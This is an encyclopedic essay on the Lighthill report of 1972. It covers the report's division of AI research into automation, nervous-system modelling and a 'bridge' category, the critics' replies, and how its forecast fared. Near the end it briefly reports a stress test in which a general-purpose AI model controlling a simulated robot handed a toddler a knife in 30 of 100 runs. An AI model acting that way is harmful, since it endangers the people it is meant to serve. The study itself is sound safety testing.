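# The Lighthill report's A-B-C classification of AI research and its verdict on the "bridge"

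## The commission and the three categories

The Lighthill report is a survey of artificial intelligence (AI) research that the British applied mathematician James Lighthill wrote in 1972 for Brian Flowers, chairman of the Science Research Council (SRC). The SRC, then the main public funder of science in British universities, published it in 1973. Lighthill sorted the field into three categories. He found some respectable progress in two of them, the automation of useful tasks and the computer modelling of the nervous system. He treated the third as an intended bridge between the other two and judged that it was failing. He also held that only the bridge made AI a single subject, so his verdict on it put the whole field in question. Funding for AI in Britain shrank afterwards, and many histories blame the report for an "AI winter", a later term for a period when funding and confidence fell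 sharply.

### AI in Britain around 1971

The main British groups were at Edinburgh and Sussex. Edinburgh's began in 1963 in a flat at 4 Hope Park Square. Its founder, Donald Michie, was a Reader in Surgical Science who had encountered computing as a wartime codebreaker at Bletchley Park. By the end of 1966, Michie had a university Department of Machine Intelligence and Perception and had persuaded two Cambridge scientists to join him: the psychologist Richard Gregory and the theoretical chemist Christopher Longuet-Higgins. According to *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University* (Howe, 2007), the three disagreed from the outset about the purpose of the research. Michie wanted design principles for intelligent robots, while Gregory and Longuet-Higgins wanted computer models that would help explain human thought. The work still went well. The group's programming language, POP-2, supported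 much later British research, and by 1973 its robot, Freddy, could assemble objects from a heap of parts.

Relations within the department were poor. Gregory left for Bristol in 1970, and the university turned the department into a School of Artificial Intelligence made up of separate units. Jon Bushell, an archivist at the Royal Society, attributes the friction partly to the administrative work Gregory left behind and partly to competition for computer equipment. Howe, who took over Gregory's laboratory, writes that the SRC heard of the discord and responded by inviting Lighthill to review the field. Lighthill (1972), in *Artificial Intelligence*, gave a more bureaucratic reason: the SRC was receiving more and more grant applications in AI, from so many disciplines that it needed an overview. The two explanations are compatible, and the price of computers was a factor in both.

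Most American AI researchers used the Digital Equipment Corporation's PDP-10, while Edinburgh had a British machine, the ICL 4130. In Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues' *Lighthill Report* (1973), the volume that carried the survey, Stuart Sutherland, professor of experimental psychology at Sussex, argued that no British group was likely to get far without access to a PDP-10. Michie agreed in the same volume, calling the need to import American machines embarrassing. He cared less about the hardware than the software. American laboratories were building up languages and programs that ran on the PDP-10, and a group without one could neither use them nor attract visitors who depended on them. Flowers already knew of the wider problem, having led the committee that reported on computers for research in January 1966. Willmott, in *Department of Computation*, recalls that one of the committee's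 difficulties was whether British manufacturers could deliver on the scale the universities needed. Bushell thinks the cost of American machines worried the SRC when it turned to Lighthill.

### How Lighthill made the survey

Lighthill held the Lucasian chair of applied mathematics at Cambridge. He was famous for his work on fluids, and a paper he published in 1952 had founded the study of sound generated by airflow. He had also directed the Royal Aircraft Establishment, the government's aviation laboratory, and had more recently taken an interest in biology. He had no background in AI, and Flowers chose him partly for that reason, because he wanted someone from outside the field with research experience in several disciplines.

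Flowers wrote to Lighthill on 20 September 1971. In *What is science for?*, the historian Jon Agar (2020) worked through Lighthill's papers and concluded that the SRC had given a supposedly independent inquiry a preliminary steer. However, Agar's account of Lighthill's earlier career suggests that Lighthill would have reached much the same view without it.

The work took 39 days, for which Lighthill charged £12.60 a day, or £491.40 in all. He read, wrote to people, visited Edinburgh, and sent Flowers the result on 23 March 1972. A planned follow-up group had Flowers as chair and six members, including Lighthill and Sutherland. None of the six worked at Edinburgh. Michie nevertheless obtained a copy of the first 35 pages of Flowers's submission to the SRC, and by August he had written a long rebuttal, which he never published.

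In April 1973 the SRC published the survey, in a version dated July 1972, as the first part of a "paper symposium", followed by a reply from Sutherland and comments from Longuet-Higgins, Michie and the Cambridge computer scientist Roger Needham. This version left out every specific comment on British research, which spared individuals but made the survey hard to answer. Michie asked whether the assessment of robot-building covered experimental robotics in the United Kingdom and, if so, why Lighthill had not plainly said so.

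Michie also had a procedural objection, which he set out most fully in *Lighthill 17 years on* (Michie, 1990). A June 1972 review by the SRC's Computing Science Committee had already marked machine intelligence as one of three topics of long-range research for increased support. Michie argued that Lighthill's survey was a personal commission by the chairman. It never went to the SRC's governing Council, so the SRC formally remained committed to the policy in its own, favourable review.

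Flowers turned to Lighthill before the Council published its review, not afterward as Michie implied. Flowers had read the review only in draft. His letter dates from September 1971, and he received Lighthill's survey three months before the review came out. Longuet-Higgins thought the review made a poor case for machine intelligence, since it grouped a mixed set of topics together mainly because none of them seemed to require the study of human thought. Michie's point about authority still holds, because a panel of computing professionals had recommended special encouragement for the field and an outsider's private opinion ended up carrying more weight. Lighthill had not asked for that. He described his survey as a lay person's view to set beside the specialist reports, among which he named the Computing Science review.

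The argument over whom Lighthill had consulted was sharper. He listed 51 people whose published work, letters or conversation had helped him, including leading Americans such as Marvin Minsky of MIT and John McCarthy of Stanford. Michie replied that Lighthill had only read these Americans and had never asked for their opinions, although by Michie's estimate the United States was supporting at least twenty times as much AI research as Britain. The archive gives Michie some support. Agar prints many names from Lighthill's list of outside people to approach, and all of them worked at British institutions. McCarthy's review of the symposium, *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, made the related complaint that Lighthill referred to many authors but to no specific papers. This is nearly true, since the only work Lighthill discussed by title was Terry Winograd's doctoral thesis, *Understanding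 Natural Language*.

Michie gave two different accounts of whether Lighthill asked to see Freddy, the Edinburgh robot. In 1973 he asked whether Lighthill should not "have asked to see the experimental robotics work" during his visit, which implies that Lighthill never asked. In 1990 he wrote that Lighthill did ask to see the robot, but did not want anyone to operate it or the project leaders to explain it. The accounts can just about be reconciled, because Lighthill could have asked to see the robot without asking to see the experimental work. But both come from Michie, who had the most reason for resentment, and the second is a recollection from 18 years after the visit. In both accounts, Lighthill formed his view of robotics without seeing Freddy operate.

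### Categories A, C and B

Lighthill classified each research project by its long-term purpose, regardless of the technique it used.

Category A stands for Advanced Automation. Its aim is to replace human beings with machines for specific purposes, whether industrial, military, mathematical or scientific. Lighthill's examples include reading printed and handwritten characters, recognising speech, translating between languages, assembling whole products, packing parcels into containers, proving theorems, and working out the structure of a chemical compound from mass-spectrometer data. He saw two themes throughout this work, retrieving information from a stored body of knowledge and solving problems. He pictured problem solving as a search through a graph in which each point is a possible state of the system and each line is a permitted move between states. The program looks for a good route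 from a starting point to a distant goal. Because category A extends ordinary automation, he wanted to judge an AI program against whatever control engineers could build for the same job.

Category C is Computer-based CNS (central nervous system) research. Researchers in this category build computer models of what the nervous system does and compare the models' performance with experimental data. Using a computer merely to process the data does not count. Examples include a neural-network model of the cerebellar cortex and models of visual memory, of how people understand sentences, and of the order in which children acquire abstract concepts. Lighthill preferred "central nervous system" to "brain" because he thought lay readers would take "brain" to mean conscious intellect and forget perception and movement. Work in category C is judged as science, so a model has to take proper account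 of what neurobiologists and psychologists have observed. It does not need a practical use, and Lighthill described the category as the pursuit of knowledge for its own sake.

Lighthill argued that A and C had very little in common. Terms such as pattern recognition and learning appear in both, but a useful machine need not work the way a nervous system does. Category A has closer ties to computer science and control engineering than to C, and C has closer ties to neurobiology and psychology than to A. If there were only these two categories, Lighthill wrote, the overlap would be minor and they would warrant "completely separate treatment" in funding and in the organisation of university departments.

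Category B covers the rest, and Lighthill gave the letter two meanings, Bridge activity and Building Robots. He used "robot" in an unusual sense, for an automatic device that mimics some range of human functions but is not meant to replace people in any useful activity. A chess program is therefore a robot, though it has no body, and a welding arm in a car factory is not. Typical category B machines play games, solve puzzles, stack coloured blocks on a table or recognise pictures in a drawing-book. Each works within a small "universe of discourse", the set of things a program has to deal with.

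Lighthill gave A and C aims of their own, but he saw B, building robots, as "justified primarily by what it can feed into" them and by the links it creates between them. General knowledge about automatic devices might help the engineer, and a device that mimics a human function might help someone trying to form a theory of that function. Lighthill called these serious arguments. He also offered less flattering reasons for the popularity of robots. He mentioned the appeal of Frankenstein and speculated that male scientists were compensating for their inability to give birth.

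Under these definitions, AI is a coherent field only if B serves as a bridge between A and C, and B merits funding only if it contributes something to them. If it contributes nothing, B loses its justification and "artificial intelligence" becomes a name for two unrelated activities. Nobody disputed that there was plenty of category B research, but Lighthill doubted that there were good reasons to pay for it. His definitions had already set the standard for B's success, independently of the evidence he brought against it. Sutherland recognized this and answered that B had scientific aims of its own.

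Because the test concerns purpose, the same subject can turn up in all three categories. The examples in this table are Lighthill's.

| Subject | Category A | Category C | Category B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Machine translation | Theories of how people process sentences | A program that converses about blocks on a table |
| Vision | Reading printed characters | Models of the visual cortex | Recognising pictures in a drawing-book |
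| Eye and hand | Assembling products | The co-ordination of perception and movement in animals | Moving and stacking coloured blocks |
| Problem solving | Industrial planning | Models for comparison with experiments on people | Chess and puzzles |

Lighthill's categories depend on a machine's purpose, so the same machine could belong to any of the three. A machine with a camera, an arm and a program that finds parts in a heap and fits them together belongs to category A if a manufacturer pays for it to take over a job on an assembly line. It is then judged by whether it is reliable and costs less than a conventional machine. If a physiologist builds it to model how animals guide their movements by sight, it belongs to category C and succeeds if its performance matches the experimental data. If a third laboratory builds it to find out how any machine could co-ordinate a camera with an arm,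 with no factory or nervous system in mind, it belongs to category B. Lighthill would then assess it by what it contributed to the manufacturer's and the physiologist's work, even if all three machines were identical.

Lighthill accepted this consequence. He expected robots aimed at practical tasks such as engineering assembly to merge into category A over the next 25 years, and robots built as models for comparison with experiments on people to merge into C. Michie found it odd that robot parcel packing went into A and computer chess into B. The test explains this, because better packing saves money and a chess program doesn't take over anyone's job.

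### Where the scheme came from

The scheme looks very much like one of Michie's. Agar found the likeness in *Computing Science in 1964*, a study of British university research that Michie delivered to the SRC. It pictured the field as a dumbbell, with one bell labelled "Advanced Computer Science and Automation" and the other "Computer-based CNS Research". The bar joining them, which Michie also called a bridge, had a question mark on it. Agar concludes that Lighthill must have based his scheme on Michie's, directly or indirectly, and calls this a remarkable irony. He infers this from the resemblance, but the resemblance is strong, since the second bell's label is almost identical to Lighthill's name for category C.

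In Michie's picture, the bar was a channel of communication, and his own subject, machine intelligence, sat inside the automation bell, close to the bar. Lighthill's one change was to turn the channel into a category of research, the bridge, which now included much of Michie's subject.

Historians differ on why Lighthill valued the bridge so little. Agar attributes it to his career-long belief that the best research is closely tied to practical problems. Lighthill held back his 1952 paper on airflow and sound for 16 months to rewrite it so that aircraft engine designers would understand it. In the early 1960s he told fellow applied mathematicians that their work had to extend from rigorous reasoning to application. He even gave a lecture in 1977 on "bridging the chasm" between examination questions and real-world problems, so he did not object to bridges in general. The closest precedent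 dates from 1966, when Lighthill sat on a panel reviewing Culham, the British nuclear fusion laboratory. He and Frank Jones, an executive at the electronics company Mullard who shared his enthusiasm for applied science, dissented and wrote a minority report.

The principle fits the survey only if "practical" is read broadly, because category C has no practical aim. Lighthill did, however, speak of a "field of application" for both A and C, and for C he meant psychology and neurobiology. He seems to have wanted research on problems that people outside the research group already had, whereas researchers in category B set their own. The commercial ambitions of Michie's group are harder to reconcile with Agar's account. In 1969 Michie and Howe founded a company to sell POP-2. Agar himself asks whether Lighthill was unaware of this side of the work or chose to set it aside.

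James Fleck had offered a rival explanation in *Development and Establishment in Artificial Intelligence* (1982), emphasizing the prestige of established disciplines. Category A had the backing of control engineering, and C that of neurobiology and psychology, but B had no older discipline to give it credibility. Fleck also described resentment of AI within universities, where it had talent, publicity and research time while other departments carried heavy teaching loads.

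The three categories don't show which explanation is right, since work without an outside problem to solve will usually lack an established discipline behind it too. Lighthill's dissent on fusion supports Agar's explanation, because he broke with the majority even though plasma physics had plenty of prestige. Fleck's account is more useful for explaining why an outsider's survey found so many willing readers in other departments. Lighthill's later remarks suggest that he was concerned with usefulness. In a letter of November 1982, he complained that some people wanted AI to dabble in the neurosciences, which were prospering, at the expense of British industry, which was not.

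## The case against category B and how its forecast turned out

Lighthill argued that researchers in categories A and C had some respectable achievements, though fewer than they had hoped for. The achievements came from programs that held a lot of detailed knowledge about one kind of problem. General methods did badly because the number of possibilities a program has to consider explodes as the problem grows. Category B was the part of the field that aimed at general abilities, so in his view it was bound to do worst. He concluded that the bridge was failing and that AI would split, with A and C each moving closer to its own field of application.

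Lighthill's critics disagreed with him about how much the combinatorial explosion ruled out, but they did not dispute that it was real. In the *Nature* article *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, Michie (1973) called it the natural enemy of anyone working in AI.

### The combinatorial explosion in numbers

Chess gives the simplest example. According to Marsland's *A Review of Game-Tree Pruning* (1986), a player has about 35 moves to choose from in an average position. If a "move" means one player's turn, a program that looks D moves ahead faces 35 to the power D final positions. That is about 1.5 million positions for four moves and 2.25 trillion for eight. A computer that assessed a million positions a second would need 1.5 seconds for the first search and 26 days for the second.

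Faster hardware barely helps. A machine 1,000 times faster searches only log 1,000 / log 35, or about 1.9, moves further, which is roughly one extra turn for each player.

These figures assume that the program examines everything, which it doesn't have to do. Suppose it has found one move that leads to an even position and is now considering another. If the opponent's first reply to the second move wins a queen for nothing, the program can drop that move at once, because the opponent's other replies can't make it any better for the program. This shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, gives the same answer as the full search. With W moves in each position, and the best move always examined first, the number of final positions falls from W^D to

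W^⌈D/2⌉ + W^⌊D/2⌋ − 1,

where the brackets round D/2 up and down. For eight moves this is 35⁴ + 35⁴ − 1, or 3,001,249, and the 26 days shrink to three seconds.

| Moves ahead | Final positions, full search | Final positions, alpha-beta at its best |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,500,625 | 2,449 |
| 8 | about 2.25 trillion | 3,001,249 |
| 12 | about 3.4 quintillion | about 3.7 billion |

At best, pruning roughly doubles the depth a program can reach for the same work, but the growth is still exponential. Programs can't achieve this best case in practice, because one that always knew the best move would not need to search. Programmers got closer to it with rules of thumb, such as trying captures first. The saving therefore comes partly from a method that works for any game of this type and partly from knowledge of chess. Marsland dates the idea of pruning to 1958 at the latest, yet Lighthill never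 mentioned it. His argument is sound against blind search, but it is much less useful for judging how far a well-guided search can get.

Sometimes a single fact removes the need to search. Michie illustrated this with a puzzle of McCarthy's, which asks whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares left when two opposite corners are cut off a chessboard. Trying out arrangements is hopeless on a large board. But the two missing squares have the same colour, and every domino covers one black square and one white, so the answer is no. Michie admitted that no program could yet find such a helpful representation of a problem by itself. Much of the dispute over category B is about whether a machine could ever acquire this kind of knowledge or people would always have to supply it.

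### Robots, blocks and chess

Lighthill's evidence against category B began with hand-eye machines, which use a camera to guide a mechanical arm. They needed a great deal of computer time to tell apart everyday objects of very different shapes, even against a fairly clean background. The engineering was also very difficult, although the goal was only the sort of co-ordination an octopus can learn. Lighthill wrote that reports from every centre doing this work were "all disenchanting". In the symposium by Lighthill and colleagues, Sutherland answered that a visit to MIT would soon dispel that impression.

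Michie could point to some progress at Stanford, where a robot was assembling a car's water pump from two main pieces, a gasket and six screws by touch alone. He also had a good explanation of why robotics was so hard. Few people are chess grandmasters, so everyone can see chess is difficult, but every adult is a grandmaster at walking and handling objects and no longer notices the skill. The Apollo computer could guide a spacecraft to the Moon because simple equations described everything it would meet. Michie thought a trip to the tobacconist was much harder, since the stairs might be blocked or the door locked. His explanation accounts for the poor results without implying that the research was misguided, but it also gives little reason to expect quick success.

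Some researchers dropped the camera and arm and gave their programs a written description of blocks on a table. Lighthill judged that these programs worked only when their programmers had put in substantial human knowledge about the problem, and that programs meant to solve problems in general had always disappointed. One of Michie's own examples supports Lighthill. A blind robot in a world with two places, "here" and "there", has to get a red object from one to the other. If the programmer describes this world in formal logic, the description must also state everything that each action leaves unchanged. Michie wrote that these extra statements made automatic reasoning intractable even for this toy problem.

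Lighthill considered chess a useful test of the more ambitious claims for AI, partly because computer manufacturers had spent money pursuing a spectacular win that would benefit them commercially. After 25 years, the best programs played like experienced amateurs at an English county club, and masters beat them easily. The programs looked a few moves ahead and scored the resulting positions with an evaluation function, a formula that weighs their features. People had devised the formula, so Lighthill credited them with the intelligence and the computer with speed. McCarthy replied that experiments had shown that choosing which moves to examine mattered even more than evaluating the positions.

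Arthur Samuel's draughts program was a better counterexample. Michie reported that it eventually learned to play like a good county player and far better than Samuel himself, so its skill did not all come from its programmer. Lighthill named draughts as a popular testing ground but did not mention Samuel's program, and he wrote that learning programs were not then considered applicable to chess.

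### SHRDLU

Lighthill devoted a postscript to one piece of research, Winograd's thesis on SHRDLU, a program that held a typed conversation in English about blocks on an imaginary table. It carried out commands to stack the blocks, asked about commands that were ambiguous or impossible, and answered questions about where the blocks were and where they had been. It used stored information about the table to interpret each sentence, working out the grammar and meaning together.

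Lighthill admired the thesis, including its writing, which he contrasted with the "depressingly turgid" style of most AI papers. He acknowledged that it had revived some researchers' belief in AI as a single subject, but he did not share that belief, because a large computer running very sophisticated software could only just hold a slow conversation about a tiny world. That world was so small that the program could settle ambiguities by proving theorems about it. Lighthill expected the combinatorial explosion to defeat any attempt to extend the method to a much wider range of subjects.

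Lighthill was right about the method, but his classification of the thesis is harder to defend. He credited it mainly to category C because its greatest influence was on psycholinguistics, the study of how people process language. Yet he also wrote that the program "can properly be described as a Robot", which puts it in B. A B project that changed theories of human language was contributing to C, which is half of what he had asked of the bridge. He also conceded some of the other half by noting that B had contributed to programming languages of wide practical value. Sutherland added that SHRDLU was not an isolated success, because it drew on ten years of earlier work in category B.

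### DENDRAL and machine translation

Lighthill's model of success in category A was DENDRAL, a program that Joshua Lederberg and Edward Feigenbaum developed to identify chemical compounds. A mass spectrometer breaks molecules into fragments and measures the mass of each one, and a chemist works out which structure could have produced those fragments. DENDRAL did the chemist's part by generating possible structures and using stored knowledge of chemistry to rule most of them out. It kept lists of required and forbidden fragments for the answer.

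Michie printed a table of DENDRAL's results. The chemical formula of one compound, di-n-decyl ether, allowed 11,428,365 structures. DENDRAL's theory and the mass spectrum cut these to 22,366, and one more measurement, a count of methyl groups, left a single candidate. Most of the compounds in the table came down to one candidate, though another ether still had 21. For certain classes of compound, the program already did better than postdoctoral chemists.

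Machine translation was the most notorious failure in category A. Lighthill cited a 1966 review by the US National Academy of Sciences, which found that enormous spending had produced very little of use. Programs based on traditional grammar had failed, and so had those based on newer linguistic theories. Michie agreed, calling language a "graveyard" of well-financed translation projects, and explained why with an example from Winograd. City councillors refused some women a permit to demonstrate because "they" feared violence, or because "they" advocated revolution. A reader needs some knowledge of politics to see that "they" means the councillors in the first case and the women in the second. A translator into French has to make the same decision, since French has different words for "they" depending on whether the group includes men. A program that translates arbitrary text therefore needs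 knowledge without any clear limit, whereas DENDRAL needed only some chemistry.

Lighthill drew the same contrast between narrow and broad problems, but it doesn't match his categories. Machine translation failed even though it belonged to A, while chess programs, which belonged to B, reached a respectable amateur standard by his own account. Most B machines worked in very small worlds, and some of the field's most general goals belonged to A. His evidence therefore counts against broad problems in any category, and against B in particular only if its researchers would never get beyond their small worlds.

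### The forecast for 1972 to 1997

Lighthill's forecast covers the 25 years to the end of the century, beyond which he refused to speculate. He expected work in A to become more specialised and move closer to control engineering. His example was a £40 million Japanese programme to automate factory assembly. He expected C to grow closer to psychology and neurobiology. He expected B to lose prestige and then funding, and the field to slowly break apart.

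Lighthill was right about specialisation. The main commercial AI of the 1980s was the expert system, a program that stored specialists' rules for one narrow job, much as DENDRAL did for chemistry. He was also right to distrust the predictions that scientists had sent him, which included an all-purpose intelligence in the 1980s and machines more intelligent than people by 2000. Michie's expectations were more modest but still optimistic. In 1973 he thought that complete working models of an integrated intelligent system, at the most primitive level, were "not very far off", but even in 1997 no robot could have gone to the tobacconist.

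Other forecasters were also too optimistic about general-purpose robots. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) collects decades of predictions about them, including a Wall Street analyst's 1983 statement that the real market for personal robots was ten years away.

The result for chess is mixed. On 11 May 1997 in New York, IBM's Deep Blue completed its match victory over the world champion, Garry Kasparov. *Mathematical moves* (Varaden, 2024) picks out that day as the one when chess engines shocked the world. Deep Blue could only play chess. It combined an evaluation function full of human expertise with an extremely fast search, which is almost exactly how Lighthill had described the programs of 1972, but he had underestimated how well that approach would eventually work. So had McCarthy, who expected master-level play to require programs that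 recognised patterns and "chess ideas". The result is also awkward for Lighthill's categories, because the most famous AI success of the 25 years covered by his forecast belonged to category B.

Lighthill was wrong on two other points. In 1972 he thought handwriting recognition was "completely out of reach", but by 1997 banks had begun to use computers to read handwritten cheques. He also expected AI to split into A and C. Instead it divided into specialities such as vision, language and robotics, each of which included some people who wanted products, some who wanted to understand the mind, and some who wanted to know how any machine could do the task.

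The forecast was good about what would work by 1997 but poor about how the field would organise itself. It was better than the predictions Lighthill argued against.

### General-purpose systems that learn

Lighthill's forecast could come true even if his reasoning was wrong. That reasoning combined two claims that looked like one in 1972: that a successful program needs a large amount of knowledge about its subject, and that people have to build this knowledge in, one subject at a time. Together they imply that a program can be capable or general, but not both.

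Commercial systems now translate text on almost any subject, and language models easily identify who "they" refers to in Winograd's sentences. Developers trained these systems on enormous collections of text instead of writing down the rules of grammar and the facts of politics. The systems still depend on human knowledge, as Lighthill said they must, but nobody had to enter it subject by subject.

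Mathematics is a harder test, because theorem-proving was one of Lighthill's clearest cases of defeat by the combinatorial explosion. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that Alpöge found it with Claude, a general-purpose AI model made by Anthropic. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day, after several independent checking programs had accepted it. Two months earlier, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), OpenAI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and had also put its results into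 Lean.

Lighthill might have pointed to the human contribution, since Alpöge is an expert and guided Claude for months. But *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a *Quanta Magazine* report in which Konstantin Kakaes contrasts this with 377 results that OpenAI released in October. Most of those results came from a single prompt, with little expert guidance.

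The combinatorial explosion remains, because the number of possible proofs still grows exponentially with their length and no computer could try them all. A trained model has learned which steps are likely to be worth trying, so it acts as a heuristic, a rule for guessing where to look. Lighthill thought the need for heuristics was a serious setback for the more ambitious versions of AI, because he assumed people would always have to provide them. Samuel's draughts program had already given some reason to doubt that assumption.

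Lighthill's pessimism has held up best in robotics. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in *MIT Technology Review*, says that the most advanced robots can perform complex tasks they have seen before but are very likely to fail at anything outside their training data, though one model came close to loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task it had never practised. In August 2026, start-ups were only beginning to test humanoid robots in homes, and experts told CBS News (*Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen*) that wider use would take years.

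The newest results are less favourable to Lighthill. Bhamidipaty and colleagues describe general-purpose models that were not built for robotics but now control robots, in some cases better than specialised models do. Claude has planned a route for a rover on Mars, a task that Michie said in 1973 would require real machine intelligence. The five Claude models they tested were nearly always safe in text, but when controlling a simulated robot they often misunderstood their surroundings, and one brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed these situations to expose failures, so the figure doesn't show how often a real robot would do this. The results still fit Michie's explanation, because the models do well at tasks people find hard to learn but badly at things people do without thinking.

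### Neural networks and the bridge

The systems that learned to translate and prove theorems are neural networks, which consist of many simple connected units. Training adjusts the strength of the connections. Lighthill discussed such networks only under category C, as models of the nervous system. He saw some value in speculative studies of networks that could classify or generalise from examples, although he thought the most significant work stayed close to biological data. He also warned that software might never reproduce the brain's ability to organise itself.

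Lighthill's critics predicted no better than he did. McCarthy found it implausible that networks of the kind the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed would learn much without additional organisation. In the symposium by Lighthill and colleagues, Longuet-Higgins predicted that programs expressing abstract theories of the mind would for some time be more valuable than mathematical models of the brain.

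Neural networks have since become the main technology of category A. Cheque-reading machines used them in the 1990s, and translation systems use them today. An idea that Lighthill placed in category C, the study of the brain, therefore transformed automation, although he had seen little overlap between A and C.

Lighthill could have replied that modern networks are poor models of the brain and that engineers adopted them because they worked. On this view, category A borrowed an idea from category C, as engineers often borrow from science, and no bridge was necessary.

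The weakness of this reply is that decades passed between the idea and its use. During that time, research on how artificial networks learn would often have failed Lighthill's tests for both A and C, because the networks were too weak to be useful to an engineer and too unlike the brain to interest a neurobiologist. The research needed funders willing to support the study of learning in machines for its own sake, which is close to what Sutherland meant when he said that B should stand for basic research. This argument is a much weaker defence of the block-stacking and logic programs that Lighthill criticised, since the networks owe little to them.

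## Objections to the classification and the answers to them

Lighthill's verdict on category B rested partly on evidence and partly on his view that B existed to serve A and C. His critics could accept much of the evidence and still reject the verdict, because they disagreed with him about B's purpose.

### Whether B has a subject of its own

In the symposium by Lighthill and colleagues, Sutherland kept the letter B but made it stand for "Basic" research. He wrote that its aim was to find out which mechanisms can produce intelligent behaviour, describe them formally and work out their principles. Two of his examples show why people in A and C would not do this work. An engineer automating aircraft landings should guide the plane down a beam, because that is cheaper than building something with a pilot's intelligence. A psychologist modelling human memory has to reproduce its limits, such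 as holding only about seven items in mind at once. Someone studying intelligence in general can ignore both constraints.

Sutherland also argued for building robots with cameras, because a programmer who types in a description of a scene has already done much of the work of seeing it. Researchers learned how messy real images are, and how much processing they need, only when they tried to make machines interpret them.

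Michie called the missing subject "Intelligence Theory" and compared robots to wind tunnels. The bridge between aircraft design and the study of bird flight is aerodynamics, which applies to both, and wind tunnels are only its test equipment. The comparison was a good one to use on Lighthill, an expert in fluids. However, Michie admitted that AI's equivalent of aerodynamics was still primitive, so he was asking the SRC to pay for robots before anyone had much of a theory. That wasn't absurd, since the first wind tunnels also came before a mature theory of flight. But with so little theory to point to, the comparison couldn't show that there was a theory of intelligence to find.

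McCarthy argued that the way to solve a problem depends more on the problem than on who or what is solving it. Chess, for example, seems to require looking ahead whether the player is a person or a computer. Any solver also has to pick out the few relevant facts from everything it knows and divide a hard problem into parts it can think about separately. If McCarthy was right, researchers could study these requirements without building a product or examining a brain.

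Needham, who largely agreed with Lighthill, saw that the case for B depended on whether such general principles existed. He doubted that there were many, but he pointed out one that researchers had already found, a theorem that Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael published in 1968. It concerns a program looking for the shortest route through a graph. For each point the program has reached, it computes

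f = g + h,

where g is the distance travelled so far and h is an estimate of the distance still to go. It always continues from the point with the lowest f. The theorem guarantees that if h is never larger than the true remaining distance, the first complete route the program accepts will be the shortest.

To prove this, suppose the program is about to accept a route of 120 miles when one of 100 miles exists. Some point on the shorter route must still be among those the program can explore next. The f of that point is at most 100, because h can't overestimate the rest of the journey. The program would therefore have picked that point before accepting the longer route. The argument doesn't depend on roads, so the result also holds for puzzles and for a robot's plans.

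One theorem is enough to show that category B could produce knowledge that wasn't specific to any one application or part of the nervous system, but it doesn't show that there was much more to find.

### Whether B was bound to fail by definition

McCarthy (1974) made this charge most sharply in a March draft of his review. He wrote that Lighthill had defined the field to exclude the researchers' own goal, had given no argument for this, and had not mentioned that anyone disagreed, although several British researchers had explained their goal in documents they sent him. McCarthy suspected that Lighthill's reason was tactical. If AI is merely a means to other ends, a funder can abandon it as soon as a better means turns up, but if it has scientific problems of its own, someone should pursue them and the funder need only decide how much to spend.

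Lighthill's wording supports the complaint that he judged category B by an aim he had given it himself. He wrote that it was enough to judge B "on its own rules and its own aims", and then concluded that the attempt to build a bridge was not succeeding. He was also inconsistent, because he allowed researchers in category C to pursue knowledge for its own sake and never explained why this was justified for the study of the nervous system but not for the study of intelligent mechanisms in general.

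Still, the definition didn't make failure inevitable, because B could have passed Lighthill's test by producing enough that was useful to A and C. He also charged that programs meant to solve problems in general had always disappointed, and that charge doesn't depend on the bridge. Even a basic science, which doesn't have to be useful, has to make progress. Sutherland answered that it would be remarkable if a handful of scientists had matched a million years of human evolution in 25 years. This is a fair reply to anyone who expected human-level machines by 1972, but it gives a funder no way to tell slow progress from none.

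### Who gets the credit for useful results

Another objection was that Lighthill assigned credit for ideas unfairly. He described B as relying heavily on ideas from A and C, but Sutherland replied that A and C had done nearly all the borrowing from B.

List processing is a good test of the classification. A programmer using a conventional language of the time had to estimate in advance how much storage each part of a program would need. In a list-processing language, each item carries a pointer to the next, so a list can grow or shrink while the program runs, and the system finds the space. According to Michie, Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon devised the technique for AI. Lighthill praised these languages warmly, but in his account of category A, as a by-product of work there and of "associated work in category B". He did not take them into account when he assessed B itself.

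For category C, Lighthill's one specific example of a concept that came from computer modelling in psychology was the visual buffer store, a brief memory for what the eye has just seen. Sutherland objected that psychologists had borrowed the idea from computer science and confirmed it by experiments that involved no programming. But the semantic network, a way of storing concepts as linked points, had come from researchers in category B and prompted many experiments on human memory.

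Needham also thought that B's defenders claimed too much. He called backtracking, in which a program that reaches a dead end returns to an earlier choice and tries another, a technique "of much antiquity". Sutherland had presented it as a recent insight that a program can't finish working out a sentence's grammar before it starts on the meaning, but Needham had met this idea 16 years earlier, when it was no longer new. He had also seen people discover the limits of strict hierarchies in library automation in the mid-1950s, in taxonomy in the early 1960s and in computer filing systems a few years later. He gave AI credit for packaging such techniques attractively in programming languages, but not for inventing them all.

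He did not, however, name an earlier origin for list processing, which he described as excellent for rich people with complicated programs to write, so that example survives his criticism. McCarthy, who created the list-processing language LISP, took a position between the two. He listed several ideas that had spread from AI into general computing, including time-sharing, which lets many people use one computer at once. He conceded that most of them had no special connection with intelligence and that people could have developed them without AI in mind, though they hadn't. On this view, the by-products were real, but they were weak evidence that the central research was succeeding.

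Lighthill forecast that successful robots would merge into A or C. If successful work always leaves B, then B can never be credited with a success. Reclassifying a project when its purpose changes is reasonable, because the categories are defined by purpose. But a laboratory robot that ends up on an assembly line is what Lighthill had said would justify B. If his forecast about robots came true, it would count in favour of the bridge, although he treated it as a sign that the field was breaking up.

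### Whether the categories sort real work

Computer chess shows how easily people could misread the scheme. Lighthill plainly treated it as part of B, and Michie read him that way. In his published review, McCarthy put chess in A, among activities that people often pursue to study intelligent behaviour. This was wrong, and McCarthy seems to have introduced the mistake late, because it is not in his March draft.

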